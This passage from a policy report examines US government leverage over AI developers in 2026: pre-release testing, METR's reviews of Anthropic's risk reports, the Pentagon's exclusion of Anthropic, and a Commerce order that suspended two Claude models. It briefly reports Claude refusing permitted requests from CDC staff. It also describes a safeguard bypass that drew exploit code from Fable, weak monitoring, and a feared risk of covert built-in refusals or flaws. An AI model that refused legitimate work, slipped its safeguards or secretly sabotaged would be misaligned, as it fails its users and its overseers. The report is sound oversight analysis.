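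The NSA probably has more hacking specialists than any of these testers, but those specialists have other duties. The June order sets aside no money for testing, though it directs the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. If several companies submitted models in the same month, the government might have to test some superficially or ask the developers to wait.

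### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic invited METR's reviews, which show how much even a cooperative company withholds. METR accepts free use of developers' models but, unlike the assessors of government cloud products, takes no payment from the companies it reviews.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions in such settings. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

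Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They were less impressed by the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

In its larger investigation, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A sharp speedup could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

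Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material, but some of that material was hard to describe without revealing it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

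Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made the findings harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger (full reply in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one for withholding it from government reviewers who can protect secrets. A company might still fear that officials would pass its secrets to a competitor.

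METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up that was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from another figure in the private report, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

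The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that read only the public report could easily have missed this.

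Companies don't always withhold this much. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes no important redactions beyond those it describes. The autumn investigation dealt more directly with how Anthropic builds better models, which may explain why the company withheld more.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good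 Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the arrangement but points out that Altman had promised the same kind of access as employees have.

### When a pass means something

A government that wants to rely on a review has to set the review's terms before testing starts. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Other experts therefore need to see the reviewer's evidence and reasoning as well as the result.

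| What the reviewer should be able to demand | What a pass could miss without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version due for release, and the same model without safeguards | Dangerous abilities behind weak filters, or changes after the test |
| Records of training and internal use, which the reviewer selects | Incidents that the developer overlooked or left out |
| Private interviews with staff | Doubts that never reached a written report |
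| More time if the developer supplies evidence late | Problems that take weeks to find |
| A written threshold, with a consequence for exceeding it | Officials relaxing the standard to suit a company |
| The right to publish findings and list what it could not check | A narrow test that looks like general approval |

Under its agreements, CAISI often receives a version of the model without safeguards. The secret framework may provide more access, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Where publishing evidence would help competitors or attackers, the reviewer could give all of it to officials with security clearance and publish a summary that lists the gaps.

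A review is probably a formality if release dates never move and no developer ever has to change a model. It is also suspicious if officials announce that a model passed without naming the dangers they tested for, or if the reviewers can't say what the company withheld. GPT-5.6's release date did move, so the government had some influence, but the 13-day delay doesn't show that anyone used the time for testing. Little is public about what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed the model in response.

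A useful rule would extend the review whenever a developer fails to supply evidence that the reviewer has requested. Withholding evidence would then delay the developer's own release, while agencies could keep using its older models. The delay would also hurt the government, because the people who repair software flaws would have to wait for a better tool. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. The government can limit the delay by hiring enough testers to finish quickly once the evidence arrives.

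## Threatening to exclude a supplier

A government can bar a supplier from all its contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with this and then did it, although Pentagon staff relied on the company's product, Claude. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that, until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI system able to run in the department's classified cloud. The department did not get the concession it wanted, and it used Claude in a war after announcing the ban.

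### Ways to exclude a company

Debarment and suspension are the usual ways to exclude an American contractor. Both are meant to protect the government from companies it can't trust, rather than to punish them. One agency's decision applies across the executive branch, but it mainly stops new contracts. Agencies can usually let existing contracts continue, and they can award new ones if they have a compelling reason.

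A supply-chain-risk designation addresses the danger that someone could tamper with a product, and it normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Defense Department can issue one under either of two laws. Congress created the first, now known as section 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

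| Measure | Grounds | Procedure | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Adequate evidence of serious misconduct, such as fraud | Starts at once, and the company can respond afterwards | New contracts across the government while an investigation or court case continues |
| Debarment | A conviction, a civil judgment or other proof of serious misconduct or poor performance | Written notice, which already bars new contracts, then time to respond | New contracts across the government, usually for up to three years |
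| Section 3252 designation | A risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | A written finding that nothing less intrusive would work, and a notice to Congress | National-security systems of the Defense Department, including subcontractors' products |
| FASCSA designation | A risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency can postpone in an emergency | The agency's own purchases and its contractors' work for it |

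Contractors cannot give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include a general-purpose AI model. A FASCSA designation can go further and require contractors to find out where their government work uses a product, report that use and end it, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

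### "Too big to debar"

In March 2010 the British arms company BAE Systems paid about $400 million in fines over corrupt practices abroad. The US government did not debar the company, because of the "collateral consequences" of debarment, and awarded it more than $6 billion in contracts over the following year.

Lawyers who call such companies "too big to debar" argue that fines of this size deter very little, especially as the authorities catch only some offenders. Debarment would deter much more. But an agency that debars its favourite contractor has to manage without it, and the remaining bidders can charge more. Officials also worry about job losses and about scaring companies away from legitimate business in risky countries. These lawyers want the government to buy from a wider range of companies, so that it can exclude any one of them and still meet its needs.

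Large companies can be excluded, though. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP, a major fuel supplier to the Pentagon, from new federal contracts after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but BP's existing contracts continued. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP accepted safety and ethics conditions and outside audits. Much like the freeze on new orders in the invented example, the suspension blocked future sales without cutting off the military's fuel.

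The available figures show that agencies rarely exclude large suppliers, but they don't show why. Robbins and Nguyen, who both used to decide such cases for the government, counted exclusions at a group of federal agencies in the 2025 financial year (*Suspension And Debarment*, 2025). They call the total "shockingly low" and find, as in earlier years, that agencies exclude small American firms far more often than large ones.

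This doesn't prove that agencies are lenient towards important suppliers, because there are many more small contractors than large ones and the count doesn't compare companies accused of similar misconduct. Robbins and Nguyen also report that officials now often talk to a company before sending it any formal notice, and that the threat of exclusion is one reason companies improve their compliance programmes at that stage. An absence of exclusions could therefore mean either that the threat always works or that officials never dare to carry it out, and an observer can only tell which by looking at what the companies changed.

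### The two usage limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied a special version, Claude Gov, through its partners' platforms, and received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

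In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in the lawsuit that followed.

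In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. He gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services and told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks this covers a supplier's technical safeguards as well as its contract terms.

GSA, the central purchasing agency, then drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies that would forbid an AI system to refuse work because of its supplier's own policies. An agency might want this to avoid problems like one in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. But the clause would presumably also forbid refusals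 that most people would want, unless some law already prohibited the request.

### The argument over a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and commanders, not software companies, answer for military operations. If every supplier had its own limits, an officer might discover in the middle of an operation that a tool wouldn't do a lawful task. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

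Michael's other example concerned the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which media reports in the court record identify as this raid. According to Michael, the question left the department seriously unsure whether Anthropic would keep Claude running. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to this use of Claude.

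Anthropic based its case partly on its training and testing of Claude, from which it judged that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Anthropic did not claim a right to keep the work.

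Once Claude is installed on the department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it, so the fear that the company could shut it down during an operation turned out to be unfounded. The government dropped this argument in court and argued, more convincingly, that Anthropic trains every new version and could build in refusals or flaws that are hard to detect.

Lin pointed out that that concern applies to every developer whose model the department uses. The department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. Testing should catch a model that openly refuses a common task, though a subtle change would be harder to find. The department could keep using an old version it trusted, but it would fall further behind each year.

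### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

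These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. They make more sense as bargaining. The designation would hurt Anthropic, and the Defense Production Act would let the department keep Claude anyway. It is unclear whether the Act can force a developer to give up its usage limits, and the department never tried to use it that way.

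Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, saying it "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that period.

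Hegseth then ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor and supplier from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and gave Anthropic up to six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The ban on commercial activity was potentially the most damaging measure. Amazon, for example, sells Claude through its cloud and also works for the Pentagon, so it would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

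The formal designations, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, were much narrower. They barred Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, but contractors could still use it for other customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that the wider ban had no basis in law. *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, by thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who warned against calling this a retreat. He argued that the department had used section 3252 as fully as it could, and that the designation looked mild only because Hegseth had threatened something beyond his powers.

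The two sides kept negotiating even then. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". He still required only one change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a passage that thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* takes to be about domestic surveillance. Seventeen minutes after the email, according to the same post, a memo leaked to the press in which Amodei had told Anthropic's staff that many of the public statements by OpenAI and the department were "just straight up lies". The leak may have been why no agreement followed, but the department had already signed the designations when the memo leaked.

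### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. They had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that it was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The published terms permit "any lawful use" and refer to existing rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March Altman announced amendments that bar the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and require its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, to get a separate agreement before using it.

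These limits cover much of what Anthropic had asked for. Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets them. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits that depend on laws and policies the Pentagon interprets. She also suggests that the word "intentionally" might permit surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task.

OpenAI says it relies mostly on technical controls. It runs the model only in the cloud, controls access and monitoring, and can update the filters that check how people use it. If this is accurate, OpenAI can interfere with its model more easily than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. The department accepted the arrangement anyway, which suggests that it objected less to a supplier being able to block a use than to a supplier claiming the right to. It is not publicly known what happens if OpenAI's filters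 block something lawful, though Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress requires cases under FASCSA to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March, in the California case, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. Her ruling left the department free to stop using Claude by any ordinary lawful means.

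On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but considered it more serious for judges to decide how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". They did not yet decide whether the designation was lawful. For the time being, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained.

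Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because the FASCSA designation was still in force. The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

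| Issue | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes. Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary | No. Under FASCSA, training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
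| Did Anthropic have a right to advance notice? | Yes, because the government had not shown an emergency | No, because the department needed to act quickly |
| Did the department properly rule out milder measures? | No. Nothing showed that it had considered any | Yes. Checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld by two judges to one |

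Both readings of the law can be right because the statutes use different words, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of section 3252. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which appears in FASCSA beside words like "sabotage", implied deception, and that Congress had not intended the law to cover a contractor honestly and openly enforcing its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

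The majority's reading makes some practical sense, because a supplier's good intentions don't help a commander whose software fails during an operation. But a law that ignores motive gives the government powerful leverage in ordinary disputes over contract terms, where both sides may be acting in good faith.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

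Michael has since described the dispute more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, which makes it useless to arms manufacturers. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic has permitted weapons development. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter commercial terms, which would matter for a contractor that bought Claude on the open market.

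### How dependence affected the sanction

The Pentagon's reliance on Claude delayed the sanction. Hegseth announced that it would take effect immediately, but the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. The military used Claude in the war with Iran, which began within days of the announcement. The Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets through Palantir's Maven system.

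Because the government depended on Claude, it was also ready to compel Anthropic to keep supplying it. According to the same newspaper, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Trump's threat of criminal consequences during the phase-out had a similar purpose. Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover, so the government probably never needed these powers. But another supplier might have cut off service immediately, so a government that plans to exclude a company it relies on has a reason to settle the terms of the handover first.

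It is harder to show that the government softened the sanction because it depended on Anthropic. The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's order, but mainly because the law allowed nothing wider. The government's treatment of Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, is better evidence. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software flaws. The government was apparently willing to make an exception for a product it thought it couldn't get elsewhere. But relations were still poor, and in June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

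The slow handover also caused a legal problem. In its case before the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that the department was requiring it to supply Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, citing the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's email and the talks about Mythos. This kind of evidence did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, which described the continuing work as limited.

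Any government that excludes a supplier for security reasons could face this problem. Removing the product overnight damages the government's own work, but if it takes six months, the supplier can argue that the danger isn't very urgent. A government can reduce the problem by recording at the start which uses it considers most dangerous and ending those first. The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision.

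Anthropic's case is an exception to the "too big to debar" argument, because the department excluded a supplier that its commanders badly wanted to keep. The department could tolerate the loss because the handover was long and OpenAI was ready to take Anthropic's place. It may also have valued the warning to other companies more than the service it lost. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

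When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said it did not for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which leaves room for other uses. His answer also doesn't show when the military stopped using Claude in operations, so outsiders can't tell whether the department met its own deadline at the start of September.

### What the threat obtained

Anthropic still has both limits. It made its largest concessions in talks before the ultimatum, when it dropped most of its other restrictions. The drafts from early March suggest that it would have accepted some rewording, but the department was making concessions too.

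The sanction hurt Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue and at least half its defence-related sales. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity lasted four weeks before Lin suspended it, and the government no longer defends it. A threat can therefore do damage without a legal basis, because customers may leave before a court rules.

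The dispute also brought Anthropic good publicity. Claude reached the top of Apple's app store during the boycott of ChatGPT, and the D.C. Circuit cited evidence that the company had gained from its refusal. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing yet, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lin's injunction had blocked the widest parts of the sanction since March, so these gains don't show that the company could have withstood the full sanction.

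Accepting the demand would also have harmed Anthropic in a way that no contract could make up for. It told the court that giving up these limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic refused, although by its own account the sanctions put billions of dollars at risk, far more than its $200 million Pentagon agreement.

The threat's effect on rival suppliers is uncertain. OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard on the day of Hegseth's order. But Hegseth said the other suppliers had never objected to it, so the government may have gained little from them that they weren't already willing to give. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want."

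The threat may have more effect the next time a supplier has doubts. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks. Henderson thought that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI's amendments show that a supplier could still win written limits a few days after the ban, but the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude, and OpenAI left it to interpret those limits.

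## Ordering a model off the market

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company could still sell Claude to everyone else. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that evening nobody could use either model, and parts of the NSA also lost access. The government won concessions within weeks, but the order's legal basis was doubtful and no court ever ruled on it.

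### A letter to one company

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter. Export restrictions normally appear in published rules. With one of these letters, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and the letter does not bind competitors that sell something similar. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced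 chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. It explained how to apply for a licence but gave no end date for the licence requirement.

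US citizens and permanent residents could still legally use both models. But the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had built the models and kept them running. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

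### What prompted the order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the findings, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

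The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging".

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that had turned up minor, already known flaws. It argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than a hundred cybersecurity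 leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

Anthropic says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't check whether officials knew of something worse.

If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a request, the company may have misjudged the risk of refusing. Nobody had used export controls this way before, so Anthropic had little reason to expect an order like this within hours. Other developers can no longer rule out such an order.

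The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. American officials worried that one of those partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, had close links to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Froman mentions this explanation and a third, that the order continued the administration's feud with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Both fit the feud theory, though Amazon's report shows that officials had received at least one security concern from outside the government.

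### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos to more than a hundred US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that the department had examined "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching someone other than the approved user, so the phrase suggests the worry about Mythos's partners had mattered. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

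Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable went back on general sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick said he lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. According to DW, Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

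Anthropic's published list is more specific. The company promised government testers expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious bypasses and give them a "significant" amount of computing power for research. Anthropic says some of this continues nearly two years of existing cooperation, so not all of it can be credited to the order. The new classifier is the clearest concession, but if Anthropic is right about the bypass, it made Fable more annoying to use and did little to improve safety.

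The power to reimpose the controls may be worth more to the government than any single promise from Anthropic, because it means the company still has something to lose if it breaks one. But no public standard defines a breach, and the Atlantic Council points out that a private agreement gives other developers little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

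The order was based on the assumption that a company exports something when it lets a foreign national use a model. Whether this is true depends on what the company is supposed to have exported.

Model weights are the easiest case, since they are plainly technology and sending a copy abroad would be an export. But when a customer sends Fable a prompt, the weights stay on the server and the customer receives only the answer. A control on the weights would cover foreign employees who work with them directly, as Rozenshtein notes, but not ordinary customers.

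For a customer inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. Using Fable may not count as a release, because users never see its weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

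BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, which makes it difficult to apply those rules to a customer abroad who uses a model remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had less reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly covered remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

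The government's best argument is probably that Fable's answers are technology. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, it has released that information. Nobody can know in advance which prompts will get past the safeguards, so the government could defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. The legality of the order therefore depends partly on how good the safeguards were.

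A second argument is that a foreign laboratory with enough access to a model could copy some of its ability without seeing the weights. The laboratory would use distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this.

Both arguments are open to good objections. The letter named the two models but didn't mention their answers or specify which controlled items the answers might help someone build. Answers nobody has asked for yet also look a lot like the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release.

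*Harvard Law Review* compares distilling a model to working out a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs, which is sometimes possible but slow and difficult. The rules still exclude object code from deemed exports, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every use of a model a deemed export. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States.

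Commerce also chose an odd rule for its letter, since the rule covers military-intelligence uses connected with certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order applied to foreign nationals of every country. The letter didn't explain what the military-intelligence use was. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had done the consultation the law requires before using that power. Anthropic could have raised another defence, the rules' exemption for software that is already widely available.

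The administration had few better options. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but the law that grants them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On these arguments, Commerce's case was strongest against Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest against foreign customers living in the United States.

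No court has settled the question. Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, and it said the harm from losing Fable was "existential". Anthropic did not sue, and its spokesperson thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Legion dropped its case after Commerce lifted the order, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government therefore did not have to defend its legal theory before a judge, and can use it again.

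### Why the order worked within hours

Anthropic had to decide whether to comply long before anyone could settle the legal argument. A company that thinks an order is unlawful can obey it and sue, or ignore it and risk prosecution. Anthropic had 90 minutes to choose, and the letter mentioned criminal penalties, so obeying was much safer.

The order was also technically easy to carry out. People use Fable through Anthropic's servers or those of a few cloud partners, so a handful of companies could stop all use at once. A chip in a foreign data centre keeps working after its maker receives a letter from the Commerce Department, and nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The department didn't need inspectors to check compliance, because anyone could see that Fable had stopped working.

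These advantages apply only to models that American companies host. Kimi K2.7's Chinese developer does not need permission from Commerce to serve its customers. If Kimi could do what worried the government about Fable, an attacker could have used Kimi instead.

The Pentagon had given its own offices up to six months to remove Claude and find replacements. The Commerce Department's order gave no one time to find a replacement, so it disrupted customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

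### Who bore the cost

Some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access too, because they had received the model through Project Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had received the older Mythos Preview only days before the order, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*. It probably kept that model, because the order named only the two new ones.

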